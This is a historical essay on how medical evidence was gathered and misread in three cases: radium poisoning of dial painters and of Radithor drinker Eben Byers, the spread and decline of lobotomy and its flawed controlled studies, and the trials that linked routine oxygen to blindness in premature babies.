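The U.S. Radium Corporation in Orange, New Jersey, used radium to make luminous paint. It employed as many as 250 young women, some only 15, to paint the numerals on watches and instruments. They shaped their brushes to a fine point with their lips and swallowed a little paint each time.

In January 1923 Martin Szamatolski, a chemist advising the state labor department, suggested in writing that radium was making dial painters ill. The dentist Theodor Blum soon described a patient with a condition he named "radium jaw". The painters' employer then asked Cecil Drinker of Harvard to inspect the plant. *Radium Dial Workers* (Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues, 2021) recounts that he, Katherine Drinker and William Castle linked the injuries to radium in a June 1924 report and published it the next year over the company's objections.

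In June 1925 Harrison Martland, the medical examiner for Essex County, found radium in the organs of a company chemist who had died of anemia. Days later he tested Sarah Maillefer, a gravely ill dial painter, by holding an electroscope, which responds to radiation, above her chest and checking her breath for radon. After she died that month, he burned samples of her bone to ash and measured the radium in them. Martland, Conlon and Knef (1925) reported the findings in *Some unrecognized dangers in the use and handling of radioactive substances*, published in the AMA's journal two years before Eben Byers began drinking Radithor.

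The dial painters provided better evidence than patients could. When a patient who took radium for anemia got worse, the doctor could blame the anemia. The painters had been exposed at work rather than treated for an illness, and most were young. They also knew one another, and their employers kept lists of names, so investigators could find them even after they had left. This mattered because Martland found that most of the early deaths came four to six years after the worker had quit. By contrast, Rowland notes that almost no private doctor's records of radium treatment have ever been found.

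The company's president offered a selection-bias explanation in 1928, writing that the company had hired "cripples" and others unfit for ordinary work out of kindness, and that the public now attributed all their ailments to radium. Such hiring could have explained a general excess of illness, but not rotting jaws or radon in the women's breath. In October 1927 doctors exhumed Amelia Maggia, a painter who had died in 1922, and found 48 micrograms of radium in her body.

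The company hired Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who at first concluded that the work was safe. He later conceded that radioactivity had contributed to one woman's death, but in April 1928 he and two colleagues tested five women who were suing the company and detected no radium. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist working for the women's lawyer, had the five women breathe over screens that flash when alpha particles hit them, and the screens flashed for all five. The company settled that June without admitting liability. The next year a federal survey counted 42 people poisoned by radioactive materials at work, 23 of whom had died.

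### Eben Byers

Byers was a Pittsburgh iron manufacturer and a former national amateur golf champion. In 1927 he fell from an upper berth on a train home from the Yale–Harvard football game and hurt his arm. His physician, Charles Clinton Moyar, prescribed Radithor. The pain eased, as it might have anyway, and Byers felt invigorated. From December 1927 he drank about three bottles a day for two years. He sent cases to friends and gave some to a horse, according to Time's April 1932 report *Radium Drinks*.

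The FTC filed its complaint against Bailey on February 5, 1930, charging that swallowed alpha rays were "destructive and poisonous" and that Radithor might seriously harm the people who took it. Byers stopped drinking it that year, when his teeth began to fall out. According to Time, his headaches and jaw pain started around autumn. Joseph Steiner, a New York X-ray specialist, recognized the symptoms because he had seen several of the dial painters. HistoryNet credits the eventual diagnosis to Flinn, who had once cleared the dial factory.

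Bailey contested the complaint for a year and a half. In September 1931 an FTC lawyer, Robert Winn, interviewed Byers at his mansion on Long Island. Surgeons had removed most of Byers's upper and lower jaws, and he could hardly speak. On September 29 Bailey told the commission he would no longer fight the case. On December 19 it barred him from calling Radithor harmless or claiming that it relieved any of the listed conditions. He could still have sold it without those claims, but his company seems to have closed by early 1931.

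Byers died in March 1932, aged 51. The autopsy showed a brain abscess and the destruction of his jaws. Early estimates of the radium in his body varied widely. Argonne's researchers used measurements taken after an exhumation in 1965 to calculate that he had swallowed about 5,000 microcuries, or about 2,500 bottles' worth, which fits the reports of his habit fairly well.

Moyar denied that radium was to blame. He told reporters that Byers had died of "a combination of blood diseases which had induced gout", that no patient of his had ever died from radium treatment, and that he had drunk as much of the water himself and was healthy at 51. He may have been telling the truth about himself, but his good health in 1932 was poor evidence that the water was safe, because most people who took radium escaped visible injury and the cancers could take decades to appear.

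### What the doctors and Bailey believed

Several doctors trusted radium enough to take it, and any who stayed well would have had no reason to stop if they judged it by their own health. C. Everett Field, who reported giving 6,000 intravenous treatments, died at 81 with radium still in his body. Findley John, a Midwestern doctor, gave it to hundreds of patients, to his wife and to himself, and was alive at 82. Researchers later traced 29 of his patients, and six had developed cancers of kinds that radium causes. They found some of the 29 because those patients were ill, so six in 29 overstates the risk to his patients as a whole.

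Bailey's record is much worse. A court had jailed him for taking deposits on cars he had no means of building, and another had fined him over a fake impotence cure. The FTC charged that he had done no research on Radithor, that his "laboratory" only diluted a solution he bought from the U.S. Radium Corporation, and that he had written publications that appeared under doctors' names. In the end, he did not contest the charges.

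Yet he seems to have used radium heavily. He died of bladder cancer in 1949, and when researchers exhumed him in 1970 they calculated that about 300 microcuries had entered his blood. If he drank it all, that equals some 750 bottles of Radithor. He could have absorbed part of it by handling radium at work, but a man who thought the drink was poison would probably not have carried so much. The likeliest reading is that Bailey lied about his evidence and credentials while believing, or at least not doubting, that radium was safe. (Popular Science says that radium probably caused his cancer, though bladder cancer is not one of the two types that Rowland lists as known effects.)

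### Why Byers's death mattered

The dial painters' injuries had some effect on the medical use of radium. Field's lucrative practice lasted only until the hazards became known in the late 1920s, and by 1932, according to Time, few people still drank radioactive water on a doctor's orders. Officials also began acting before Byers was known to be ill. The Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint against another seller (*American Radium Products Company*, 1933) six days before it charged Bailey. Byers's death therefore did not start the campaign, and Radithor was probably already off the market when he died.

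The workers' case had not ended the trade, partly because the danger to them seemed to have its own solution. Factories told painters to stop putting brushes in their mouths, and by about 1927 most had stopped. This protected later workers without raising the question of people who swallowed radium on purpose. Some investigators also blamed only mesothorium, not ordinary radium. Many leading radium scientists had money in the industry, which the Science Museum Group's *The Radium Girls* gives as a reason for their silence about radium's dangers.

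The law also made a difference. The women had claims against an employer, whereas the FTC could act against false advertising, and a customer harmed by the advertised product was a far better witness in such a case. The 1906 drug law was little help because Radithor's label stated its contents accurately. Bailey gave up his defense within weeks of Byers's interview, which suggests that the testimony was decisive, although he later blamed the Depression for the failure of his business.

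Byers's wealth let him poison himself more severely than most customers could afford to. Three bottles a day cost about $1,100 a year at the list price, compared with the $1,440 a year Hughes had earned as a government physicist. Byers's prominence also put the story in the national press, and newspapers reported that the FTC was speeding up its inquiry and that health officials were checking drug wholesalers. The AMA withdrew its approval of radium solutions the same year.

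The publicity did not persuade everyone. James Walker, the mayor of New York, drank radon-charged water three times a day on a friend's advice, and told reporters after Byers's death, "I won't stop using it." Some doctors also still believed in treating patients with internal radium. *Treating infections with ionizing radiation* describes how, from the 1940s to the mid-1950s, they injected radium-224, a short-lived form, into children with tuberculosis of the bone. They chose it because it collects in bone.

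## Why did lobotomy spread, and what ended it?

In a lobotomy, a surgeon cut the nerve fibers connecting a psychiatric patient's frontal lobes to the rest of the brain. Unlike drinking Radithor, which a customer could stop, the operation was irreversible. Surgeons still performed it on tens of thousands of people, and its inventor, the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz, won a Nobel Prize for it.

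Moniz and the surgeon Almeida Lima began operating in Lisbon in November 1935. They drilled holes in the skull and at first injected alcohol to destroy nerve fibers. They then switched to a leucotome, an instrument they used to cut six cores in the white matter on each side, according to *The Legacy of Egas Moniz*. Moniz called the operation leucotomy, and British doctors kept that name.

Moniz believed that dominant ideas took over the minds of psychiatric patients because certain connections between their brain cells had become fixed, and that cutting those connections would free the patient. He relied mainly on reports of people with brain injuries and tumors, and he had discussed an operation with Lima in 1933. Many accounts instead trace the idea to a 1935 lecture about chimpanzees that grew calmer after losing part of their frontal lobes, but the English psychiatrist Ashley Robin, in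 *A Controlled Study of Leucotomy*, found less than half a page on that lecture in Moniz's own book. Surgeons had already reached the frontal lobes without much inconvenience to their patients, so Moniz felt sure he would "do no harm even if we did not achieve success".

By the end of January 1936, Moniz had operated on 20 patients, and he reported that seven were cured, seven had improved and six were unchanged. He had followed the earliest patients for three months at most and the latest for one month. The patients came from other doctors' wards. When some seemed apathetic afterward, he suggested that they might have been apathetic before, since they "were not very well known". *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* points out that in 1937 he called the operation "always safe" and reported no adverse events.

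### Hospitals with little else to offer

Long-term patients in mental hospitals had little chance of leaving. In England and Wales in 1949, the chance of discharge was 1 in 14 after two years and about 1 in 200 after 25 years, according to official figures that Robin reprints. Doctors had tried prolonged sleep, malarial fever, insulin comas and artificial seizures, but patients often relapsed after seeming to recover. The hospitals were also short of staff. *Family influence and psychiatric care* (Nicole Baur, 2013) describes how nurses at the Devon County Lunatic Asylum used powerful sedatives to keep noisy patients quiet.

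The American neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts took up the operation in September 1936 and completed 20 cases by mid-December. They cut through the side of the head and named their version lobotomy. Freeman later popularized a quicker method, the transorbital lobotomy. He stunned the patient with an electric shock, pushed an instrument like an ice pick through the bone above the eye, and swept it through the frontal lobe. He needed no surgeon or anesthetist, and did not follow proper sterile technique. Watts and other neurosurgeons distanced themselves from the method, according to *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* (Staudt, Herring and colleagues, 2019).

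British surgeons had lobotomized about 350 people by 1943, 1,000 by the end of 1944 and an estimated 8,000 by 1952. The American total had passed 18,000 by 1951. In the summer of 1952, 228 patients in West Virginia had transorbital lobotomies in twelve days as part of Freeman's project there.

Moniz's 1949 Nobel Prize increased public demand for lobotomy. In Devon, relatives asked for the operation more often after they heard about the prize on the radio. The superintendent resisted the pressure, so some families moved the patient to a hospital that would operate. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* lists six reasons for lobotomy's spread from Elliot Valenstein's history *Great and Desperate Cures*. The first is desperate patients and families, and the others include ambitious doctors, uncritical newspapers and the cost of running state hospitals.

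### What families and doctors wanted

Some patients asked for the operation themselves. Wilma Rogers, aged 24, had tried many drugs and at least six psychiatrists before Freeman operated on her twice in 1954. At the end of that year she wrote to ask when he would operate a third time. She compared herself to a prisoner whose bars were made of anxiety, and promised to buy a calendar and mark off the days. She killed herself in 1956. The historian Mical Raz quotes her letters, along with many from relatives, in *Interpreting lobotomy* (2014).

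Families often judged the result by whether the patient could work and whether the suffering had stopped. One daughter reported that her mother had "developed into a pretty reliable dishwasher". A father wrote that his son had no emotional reactions at all, and so "is spared of any mental torment". The parents were thankful, even though their son was still in an institution and the surgery had given him seizures. During one seizure he had fallen on a heating pipe and been badly burned. One woman died after a second operation, and her sister wrote to thank the doctors for their concern.

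Freeman gave similar reasons, telling the dead woman's sister that surgery had offered "the only opportunity for giving her peace of mind". In Bristol, surgeons operated on 178 patients in the decade from 1941. *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy* (Hare, 1952) describes the usual British criteria, which were that the patient's illness should have resisted other treatments and have a negligible chance of improving on its own.

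Historians disagree about whether this was a reasonable defense. *Frontal Leukotomy and Related Psychosurgical Procedures in the Era Before Antipsychotics (1935-1954)* (Swayze, 1995) calls the operation understandable at a time when no treatment for psychosis worked. Literary Hub's *A Brief and Awful History* rejects the argument that crowded hospitals and helpless psychiatrists made it defensible. The lack of alternatives is a good reason to try something dangerous on a person who will otherwise never recover. But doctors were poor at identifying such people, and they did not always wait to see whether a patient would recover. At Runwell Hospital in Essex, where Robin worked, 96 of 198 lobotomy patients had the operation after less than two years in the hospital.

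Freeman moved further away from treating lobotomy as a last resort. In 1938 he and Watts wanted every recognized treatment to have failed before surgery, with rare exceptions. By 1957 he was warning against delay and advising surgery for patients who were not progressing well in the second half of their first year of illness. He also listed ulcerative colitis, eczema and arthritis among the conditions that had "yielded to leucotomy".

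### When damage counted as improvement

The most common effects of lobotomy included apathy, loss of initiative, childishness and a lack of concern about the future. Violent or terrified patients who became apathetic were easier to look after in a crowded ward. In 1943 the Devon superintendent expected the operation to improve some patients and to spare nurses "very unpleasant duties". A doctor who recorded a newly apathetic patient as improved was reporting a real change in behavior, but that change could also be a sign of brain damage.

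Two pathologists, McLardy and Meyer, examined the brains of lobotomy patients and reported in 1949 that improvement increased with the amount of frontal cortex the surgeon had cut off. Roughly the same cuts were associated with changes in personality. If McLardy and Meyer were right, surgeons could not expect to keep the benefit and avoid the damage by cutting more accurately. The personality changes also help explain why patients seldom complained. The Swedish psychiatrist Gösta Rylander found that patients could seem normal in an examination but react differently in ordinary life. When he asked whether anything unpleasant had changed, they always said no.

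Going home was a better outcome than being quiet on a ward, but it did not prove recovery either. Some patients became more demented but quieter, which made them easier for a family to accept. The geneticist Lionel Penrose warned in 1944 that lobotomy might enable a person to live at home by altering the personality, and that this was a cure only "in a social sense". In a comparison of 25 pairs of patients, published in 1954, doctors saw marked improvement within the hospital in 44 percent of those who had the operation and 4 percent of those who did not. But the operated patients were significantly worse at understanding a situation as a whole, and only one of them had gone home.

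Doctors could also overlook obvious failures. A 1943 British report on 50 patients stated that none was worse after treatment, although two had died. Officials later attributed 180 deaths in England and Wales between 1947 and 1952 to the operation, about 2 percent of patients. Bleeding in the brain caused a third of these deaths.

### Good results without a comparison

A 1947 survey of 1,000 British cases found that 35 percent had left the hospital recovered or improved, and that another 32 percent had improved but remained there. But many patients recovered without surgery. Before lobotomy reached Britain or America, one study had followed 626 people with psychosis who received no special treatment, and half recovered or improved. Another review of nearly 4,000 people with schizophrenia found that about a quarter went home. A good outcome in a third of lobotomy patients was therefore weak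 evidence for the operation. The comparison does not show that lobotomy was useless, because the patients in these two studies had often been ill for less time than the ones surgeons chose.

Doctors then looked for the patients who responded best. Lobotomy seemed to work better in depression than in schizophrenia, and better in people who had fallen ill recently and had done well in life before. Robin noticed that doctors had used the same signs to predict recovery before anyone performed lobotomies. Because they mistook these patients' good prospects for a response to lobotomy, some psychiatrists prescribed it for recent illnesses before they had even tried electroshock.

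Bad results appeared early too. In *Disappointing Results with Bilateral Prefrontal Lobotomy in Chronic Schizophrenia* (1943), Heilbrunn and Hletko reported 11 operations, ten of them for chronic schizophrenia. Two patients improved insignificantly, and one became decidedly worse and developed seizures. They advised against the operation in chronic schizophrenia. If a third of such patients benefited, there would be only about a 1 percent chance of seeing no worthwhile improvement in 11 operations. But the series had no control group and provided no evidence about depression. Moniz had conceded from the start that schizophrenia responded poorly, so his followers could accept the result and keep operating on depressed patients, many of whom would have recovered without surgery.

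Surgeons more often compared one operation with another. *Prefrontal Lobotomy and Transorbital Leucotomy*, a study of 175 patients, found that the ice-pick method gave similar results with fewer deaths, seizures and personality changes. It also reported many failures, frequent relapses and no valid way to predict who would benefit. Since everyone in the study had surgery, it could show which operation was safer but not whether either helped.

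### Who should the controls be?

The Columbia-Greystone project in New York and New Jersey, whose first results appeared in 1949, was the most ambitious early attempt to compare patients who had surgery with patients who did not. The team chose 48 patients from a hospital of 5,700, paired them, and operated on one patient in each pair. Both groups received equally intense rehabilitation. The doctors also drew blood from the controls to mimic surgical blood loss.

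They did not randomly choose which patient in each pair had surgery. Ten patients were too ill for surgery and became controls. In the other 14 pairs, the patient with the worse outlook became the control. All four patients with manic depression were in the operated group. After a year, eight operated patients and three controls were out of the hospital. The difference favors lobotomy but could be due to chance because the groups were small, and the operated patients had better prospects from the start. In a follow-up with more patients, 19 percent of the operated patients and 11 percent of the controls were out after two to four years, a difference that chance could also explain.

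The doctors had considered all 48 patients virtually hopeless, yet four of the controls went home within seven months. Extra attention and rehabilitation may have helped them, or the doctors may have misjudged their chances. Either explanation weakens the argument that surgery was justified because patients seemed beyond help.

By 1951 several research groups were using controls, but they chose them in very different ways. Harry Solomon, who led the lobotomy work in Boston, admitted that his team had none and left open whether another treatment could have done as well. A surgeon named Livingston used a sham operation, opening every patient's skull but leaving the brain uncut in one out of four. None of the sham patients improved, while 15 of the others did. This was the best control of the period, because patients, families and nurses all saw a shaved head and stitches whether or not the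 brain had been cut. But there were only four sham patients, and Livingston watched them for one to three months before giving them the real operation.

A team led by Friedman compared lobotomy patients with controls whom doctors had also selected for the operation but whose families had refused it. After two years, 37 percent of the operated patients had left the hospital, compared with 2 percent of the controls. The team described the groups as closely matched, but when Robin tested the published figures, he found significant differences in sex, age, length of stay and six of 26 kinds of symptom. Families who agree to surgery may also be more willing to take the patient home.

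Freeman's West Virginia project also used refusals as a comparison group, and got almost identical results. But surgery wasn't the only difference in how the staff treated the groups. Operated patients attended lectures on how to recover and mass meetings with improved patients. Staff tried to send them home within two weeks, and urged families to persevere while the patients were lazy, irritable and defiant. They offered further electroshock to patients who returned to the hospital. The project could show that this whole program got people out of the hospital for a year, but not that the surgery was responsible.

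In 1955 a doctor named Powell compared 71 West Virginia patients, five years after transorbital lobotomy, with 71 controls from the same period. This time more of the controls had left the hospital. The controls had been ill for less time, so this does not prove that surgery kept people in the hospital, but it does show how much the choice of controls could change the result.

| Study and measure | Operated patients | Unoperated patients | Main weakness |
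|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia-Greystone, out after one year | 8 of 24 | 3 of 24 | Small groups; controls had a worse outlook |
| Friedman, released within two years | 37% of 254 | 2% of 100 | Controls' families had refused surgery |
| Freeman in West Virginia, out after one year | 85 of 228 | 5 of 202 | Only operated patients got the recovery program |
| Powell in West Virginia, released within five years | 22 of 71 | 37 of 71 | Controls had been ill for less time |
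| Robin, released after the operation date | 84 of 198 | 80 of 198 | Doctors had chosen who had surgery |

### Robin's 198 pairs

Robin, who published his comparison in 1958, had himself prescribed a few lobotomies. He thought a new trial would take too long for an operation with permanent effects, so he used the records of patients who had already had it. For each of Runwell's 198 lobotomy patients, he found another patient of the same sex and similar age who had entered the hospital at about the same time and was still there on the day of the operation. If he could not find an exact match, he generally chose someone with a worse outlook, which gave lobotomy a slight advantage in the comparison.

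He followed the patients until the end of 1955, in some cases for 13 years after surgery. Lobotomy had not increased the number who left the hospital, sent them home sooner or kept them out longer. Forty-two operated patients and 38 controls had gone home and stayed out of mental hospitals. Among those still in the hospital, operated patients had not moved to less restrictive wards more often than controls. Lobotomy showed no advantage even on these measures, which were the most likely to favor it because a docile patient could count as a success.

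Patients with schizophrenia who had surgery were at first more likely to go home than those who did not, but they were also more likely to return, and by the end the difference had disappeared. A researcher who stopped after a year could have reported a success. Short follow-up had also hidden a harm. A 1946 report on 106 Runwell patients gave the rate of epilepsy after lobotomy as 6 percent, but it was 18 percent in the 60 schizophrenia pairs that Robin studied most closely.

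A study of this size could have missed a modest effect. Its figures are consistent with lobotomy lowering the release rate by up to about 8 percentage points or raising it by up to about 12, but not with the 35-point gaps in the studies by Friedman and Freeman. Selection bias is a more serious concern, because if doctors picked the most disturbed patients for surgery, equal results could conceal a benefit. Robin therefore compared the 60 pairs on their work records, family histories, earlier treatments and behavior in the first three months after admission, and found few differences. He could not rule out that the surgical patients had been worse just before the operation. Only a randomized trial could have settled whether surgery helped.

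He also had little direct evidence about suffering, which mattered most to many families. In June 1957 he had nurses rate the patients from the schizophrenia pairs who were still in the hospital, without telling them that the ratings were for a study of lobotomy. They recorded no significant difference in mood or emotion. This is evidence against large, lasting relief, but the ratings did not cover patients with depression or those who had gone home.

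The next large study, Tooth and Newton's survey *Leucotomy in England and Wales, 1942-1954* (1961), covered over 10,000 patients, of whom more than 40 percent had recovered or greatly improved, by Baur's account. Baur doubts the figure because the survey came too soon to assess long-term effects, but even the last patients had had their operations some seven years before it appeared. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem, because 40 percent of Robin's unoperated patients had also gone home. In 1964 the Canadian doctors McKenzie and Kaczanowski compared 183 lobotomy patients with similar patients who had not had surgery, and found no significant difference in discharge after five years. Their study also relied on matching, so it had the same basic weakness as Robin's, but it reproduced Robin's result in a second hospital system. Swayze, reviewing work published up to 1954, describes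 a similar pattern, in which short-term studies supported the operation and long-term controlled ones gave mixed results.

### The Soviet ban

The Soviet Union banned lobotomy on December 9, 1950, a year after Moniz's Nobel Prize. Doctors there had used it since 1944 for schizophrenia and severe pain. Benjamin Zajicek's *Banning the Soviet Lobotomy* (2017) shows that its defenders, much like those in the West, called it a last resort that made patients more manageable and allowed some to return to work. Their opponents saw mental illness as a process involving the whole body, and thought that the injury to the brain mattered more than any change in behavior. This was a serious medical and ethical objection, because lobotomy's success was usually judged by patients' behavior.

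The objection prevailed through politics. Between 1947 and 1949, psychiatrists competing for control of institutions began attacking each other with slogans from Communist Party campaigns. The party then persecuted Jewish psychiatrists and demanded that everyone follow the theories of Ivan Pavlov, the physiologist who studied conditioned reflexes. It also took up the dispute over lobotomy as part of its campaign against Western influence.

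Lobotomy ended quickly in the Soviet Union after the party newspaper *Pravda* printed a letter from two provincial doctors who called it an example of the "impotence of bourgeois medicine". The Ministry of Health summoned its scientific council the next day. *Why was psychosurgery prohibited in the USSR?* (Lichterman, 2006) draws on the unpublished record of that meeting. Defenders of lobotomy pointed to the growing number of hopeless, chronically ill patients, while critics compared its results to the ideas of "American imperialists, who are looking for robots". The decree that followed condemned lobotomy for contradicting Pavlov's principles, and several leading Jewish psychiatrists and neurosurgeons then lost their jobs on the pretext that they had performed it.

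A version of the order that Robin quotes also claims that controlled checks had found lobotomy no better than other treatments. He could find no details of these checks, so it is hard to know how much evidence they provided. Soviet officials later presented the ban as a matter of principle. TIME's *Pavlov Rides Again* quotes a Soviet professor telling a congress in Vienna that lobotomy "violates the principles of humanity".

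The ban probably spared many people a useless injury, and it came long before Western doctors gave up the operation. But the officials behind it were enforcing a doctrine and could have banned a good treatment in the same way. The ban also did nothing to improve conditions in the hospitals. In 1954 a man complained to the authorities that his 17-year-old brother was living with 62 other patients in a room meant for 27.

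### Did a new drug end lobotomy?

Staudt and colleagues give the usual explanation for lobotomy's decline in the West. Doctors and the public had begun to turn against it in the 1950s, but new drugs "finally turned the tide". The most important was chlorpromazine, which calmed agitated patients and reduced hallucinations.

According to Zajicek (2019), in *The Psychopharmacological Revolution in the USSR*, French chemists first made chlorpromazine in December 1950, the month the Soviet Union banned lobotomy. Psychiatrists in Paris tried the drug in late 1951 and early 1952, American and European hospitals generally adopted it in 1954, and Moscow doctors began testing it that October. The drug therefore had no part in the Soviet decision, which shows that a country could stop lobotomies without a replacement.

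In Britain and the United States, the timing fits the usual explanation much better. An estimated 8,000 people in England and Wales had undergone the operation by the end of 1952 and over 10,000 by the end of 1954, which implies about 1,000 a year just before the drug arrived. The two totals come from different counts, and there could have been a gradual decline within the period, but there is no sign of a collapse. Harvard, Yale and Columbia were still performing versions of the operation well into the 1950s, according to Literary Hub.

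The strongest controlled studies came too late to have started the decline. Robin published four years after chlorpromazine entered general use, and McKenzie and Kaczanowski ten years after. The Columbia-Greystone results were available in 1949, but they were ambiguous, and surgeons kept performing lobotomies. Ken Kesey's novel *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, which helped make lobotomy notorious, appeared only in 1962.

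Chlorpromazine replaced lobotomy easily because it met the same need, and hospitals could switch without anyone admitting that lobotomy had failed. Devon's doctors gave it to almost all their patients from 1954, whatever the diagnosis. Soviet psychiatrists reported that noisy wards had become quiet. They also found that the benefits often faded when treatment stopped, and that many patients on long courses developed the stiffness and tremor of Parkinson's disease. But doctors could change the dose or stop the drug, and they could try it without first deciding that a patient was hopeless.

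Chlorpromazine use and criticism of lobotomy grew in the same years, so we cannot tell from the dates how much each contributed to the decline. The dates do suggest that most Western doctors stopped before anyone had shown them good evidence that lobotomy did not work. Some doctors remained unconvinced that they needed to stop. In 1957, three years after chlorpromazine came into general use, Freeman advised operating within the first year of illness.

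## What did randomized trials reveal that doctors had missed?

Robin's lobotomy study was not randomized, so it could not rule out selection bias. Researchers ran randomized trials of two treatments already in routine use. One trial, in 1953, showed that oxygen was blinding premature babies. The other, in the late 1980s, showed that drugs for irregular heartbeats were killing heart attack survivors.

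### Why nurseries gave so much oxygen

In the early 1940s, doctors began to suspect that an unrecognized lack of oxygen was causing brain damage in premature babies. Nurseries therefore gave oxygen continuously, even to babies with no symptoms. After World War II, manufacturers designed incubators that could hold the high oxygen concentrations doctors wanted.

The Boston pediatrician Stewart Clifford found the first recognized case of retrolental fibroplasia on February 14, 1941, during a routine home visit to a girl born prematurely three months earlier. Her eyes jerked and had turned cloudy. He saw a second case within a week, and by 1945 the ophthalmologist Theodore Terry had collected 117. The disease had blinded about 10,000 children by 1953, about 7,000 of them in the United States, according to the copy of Silverman's book on the website Neonatology on the Web.

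The cause was hard to see because the injury appeared long after birth. Until 1948 many doctors thought that the babies' eyes were already abnormal at birth. That year William and Ella Owens examined more than 200 premature babies at birth and found no sign of the disease. They re-examined half of them every month, and by six months 4 percent had developed it. The first changes appeared two and a half to three and a half months after birth, when most babies had probably been off oxygen for weeks. Researchers proposed more than 50 causes, but by Silverman's count only four were tested in a prospective clinical trial.

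### Hospitals with opposite results

By 1951 several doctors suspected that oxygen caused the disease. In Birmingham, England, Mary Crosse and Philip Jameson Evans noticed that it had appeared after the new National Health Service began paying for modern incubators and plentiful oxygen. They counted three cases among 13 infants from the years of unrestricted oxygen use, and none among six after they restricted it. These numbers were too small to prove much, because even if oxygen made no difference, all three cases would fall in the larger group about 30 percent of the time.

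Kate Campbell had more data from Melbourne. At a hospital that piped oxygen into the ward and gave it to babies as a precaution, 23 of 123 infants (19 percent) developed the disease. At two hospitals that used less oxygen, 4 of 58 (7 percent) developed it. But the hospitals could have differed in many other ways, as the two New York hospitals in the ACTH comparison did.

Other hospitals reported the reverse. At Charity Hospital in New Orleans, doctors traced 96 very small babies who had each received about 50 percent oxygen for at least four weeks, and none had the disease. At Melbourne's higher rate, about 18 of them would have had it, so chance cannot explain the result. However, the doctors had only estimated the oxygen concentration and had not traced another 35 children. In Paris, 6 percent of 344 babies who received high oxygen had scarring in the eye, compared with 8 percent of 135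 who received as little as possible.

Thaddeus Szewczyk, an ophthalmologist in Illinois, thought the retina was getting too little oxygen. He described 19 babies whose retinal vessels swelled and bled after staff abruptly moved the babies from incubators to ordinary air. When the babies went back into oxygen-rich air, all improved within 24 hours, and their eyes were normal after four days.

An experiment on kittens in London suggests how Szewczyk could have seen a real improvement and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Norman Ashton and his colleagues kept three newborn kittens in 75 to 80 percent oxygen for four days. The growing vessels of the retina narrowed and then disappeared. When kittens returned to ordinary air, new vessels grew in a disorderly way and broke out of the retina into the center of the eye. Too much oxygen had destroyed the vessels, which left the retina short of oxygen.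 Putting a baby back into oxygen probably narrowed the swollen vessels for a while, which made oxygen look like a treatment for the disease rather than its cause.

### Patz and the night nurses

Arnall Patz was training as an ophthalmologist at Gallinger Municipal Hospital in Washington, D.C., when Leroy Hoeck, who ran the nursery, told him, "All that oxygen might be doing something." Patz thought this unlikely, because new blood vessels usually grow when oxygen is short. He reconsidered after reading an article on how oxygen can poison cells. In late 1949 he designed a trial, and he and Hoeck asked the National Institutes of Health for $4,000. Referees feared the two men would "kill a lot of babies by anoxia to test a wild idea", according to Silverman's book, as reproduced on Neonatology on the Web. Patz and Hoeck won the grant by promising to keep every baby in the low-oxygen group a healthy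 pink.

They assigned babies under 1.6 kilograms alternately to two groups. One group received 65 to 70 percent oxygen for four to seven weeks. The other received less than 40 percent for one day to two weeks, depending on the baby's condition. Patz recalled that the nurses were convinced the low-oxygen babies would die. At night some of the older nurses turned the oxygen on for a baby who was not supposed to have it, then turned it off before they left in the morning.

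The nurses were trying to protect the babies but may have been exposing them to the cause of the blindness. They also made the two groups more alike, which would tend to hide any harm from oxygen. Even so, 7 of the 28 high-oxygen babies developed severe disease, compared with none of the 37 low-oxygen babies. If oxygen had no effect, all seven cases would fall in the high-oxygen group only about once in 600 trials.

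When Patz and Hoeck published in 1952, many doctors still wanted better evidence. Staff could predict the next assignment because the groups alternated, and 11 of the 76 babies had dropped out of the analysis. The vitamin E trial at Johns Hopkins had also used alternation and had also looked impressive at first. Patz and Hoeck gave no survival figures, so low oxygen might have appeared to prevent blindness because it killed the frailest babies before they could go blind. They themselves asked for more rigidly controlled observations.

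### Was a larger trial ethical?

Early in 1953, most of the American pediatricians and ophthalmologists who had been studying the disease met in Bethesda, Maryland. The majority wanted a trial in several hospitals. A minority argued that the evidence against oxygen was already sufficient, so it would be immoral to give high concentrations to any more babies for an experiment. A few others objected because they thought that giving babies less oxygen would put them at an unjustified risk of death and brain damage.

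The majority replied that babies would be part of an experiment either way. Without a trial, each nursery would keep choosing its own oxygen levels, and nobody would learn much from the results. The researchers from Gallinger, who knew the defects of their own study, sided with the majority.

The planners tried to limit both risks. They put only about one-twelfth of the expected infants on routine oxygen, enrolled all of them in the first three months, and checked death rates every week.

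The dissenters were right about oxygen, but proving it harmed some children. In the trial, 12 of the 53 routine-oxygen babies whom doctors could assess had scarring from the disease. At the other group's rate, three or four would have had it, so eight or nine children probably lost some or all of their sight because of the trial. But if the hospitals had kept every baby on routine oxygen, about 133 of the 586 babies assessed would have had scarring at the routine-oxygen group's rate, compared with the 47 who did. The trial was therefore worse for its patients than an immediate end to routine oxygen, but much better than the standard care of the time.

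The trial may have been less fair to babies outside it than to those in it, because the researchers had agreed to release nothing until they had finished the study and analyzed all of it. They did so because many earlier findings had not held up. The last routine-oxygen baby entered the trial by about October 1953, and the disease usually appeared within a few months. The researchers could probably have seen the difference by the spring of 1954, but they did not announce it until September.

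### The cooperative trial

The trial ran from July 1, 1953, to June 30, 1954, in 18 hospitals. Babies were eligible if they weighed 1.5 kilograms or less and had survived for 48 hours. The hospital reported each new baby by telegram to a center in Detroit, which telegraphed back the assignment. This kept staff from seeing an assignment early by holding an envelope up to the light, or changing it by drawing another marble.

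For the first three months, the center assigned babies at each hospital in sets of three. One baby in each set, chosen at random, received routine oxygen, a concentration above 50 percent for 28 days. The other two received curtailed oxygen, no more than 50 percent and only when they clinically needed it. After 68 babies had entered the routine group, survival did not differ systematically between the groups, so every later baby received curtailed oxygen. Of the 786 babies enrolled, 166 died before they were 40 days old, and doctors could not adequately examine the eyes of another 34.

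| Babies with scarring in the eye | Routine oxygen | Curtailed oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Single births | 8 of 47 (17%) | 20 of 425 (5%) |
| Twins and other multiple births | 4 of 6 (67%) | 15 of 108 (14%) |
| All babies | 12 of 53 (23%) | 35 of 533 (7%) |

The comparison of 23 percent with 7 percent is only partly randomized, because about 136 of the curtailed-oxygen babies entered during the random stage and the rest came later. If the disease had been declining for some other reason, that would have exaggerated the difference. But the risk also rose with each additional day of oxygen, for up to two weeks, and Ashton had shown in kittens how the injury could happen. Together these findings make a strong case that oxygen was the main cause.

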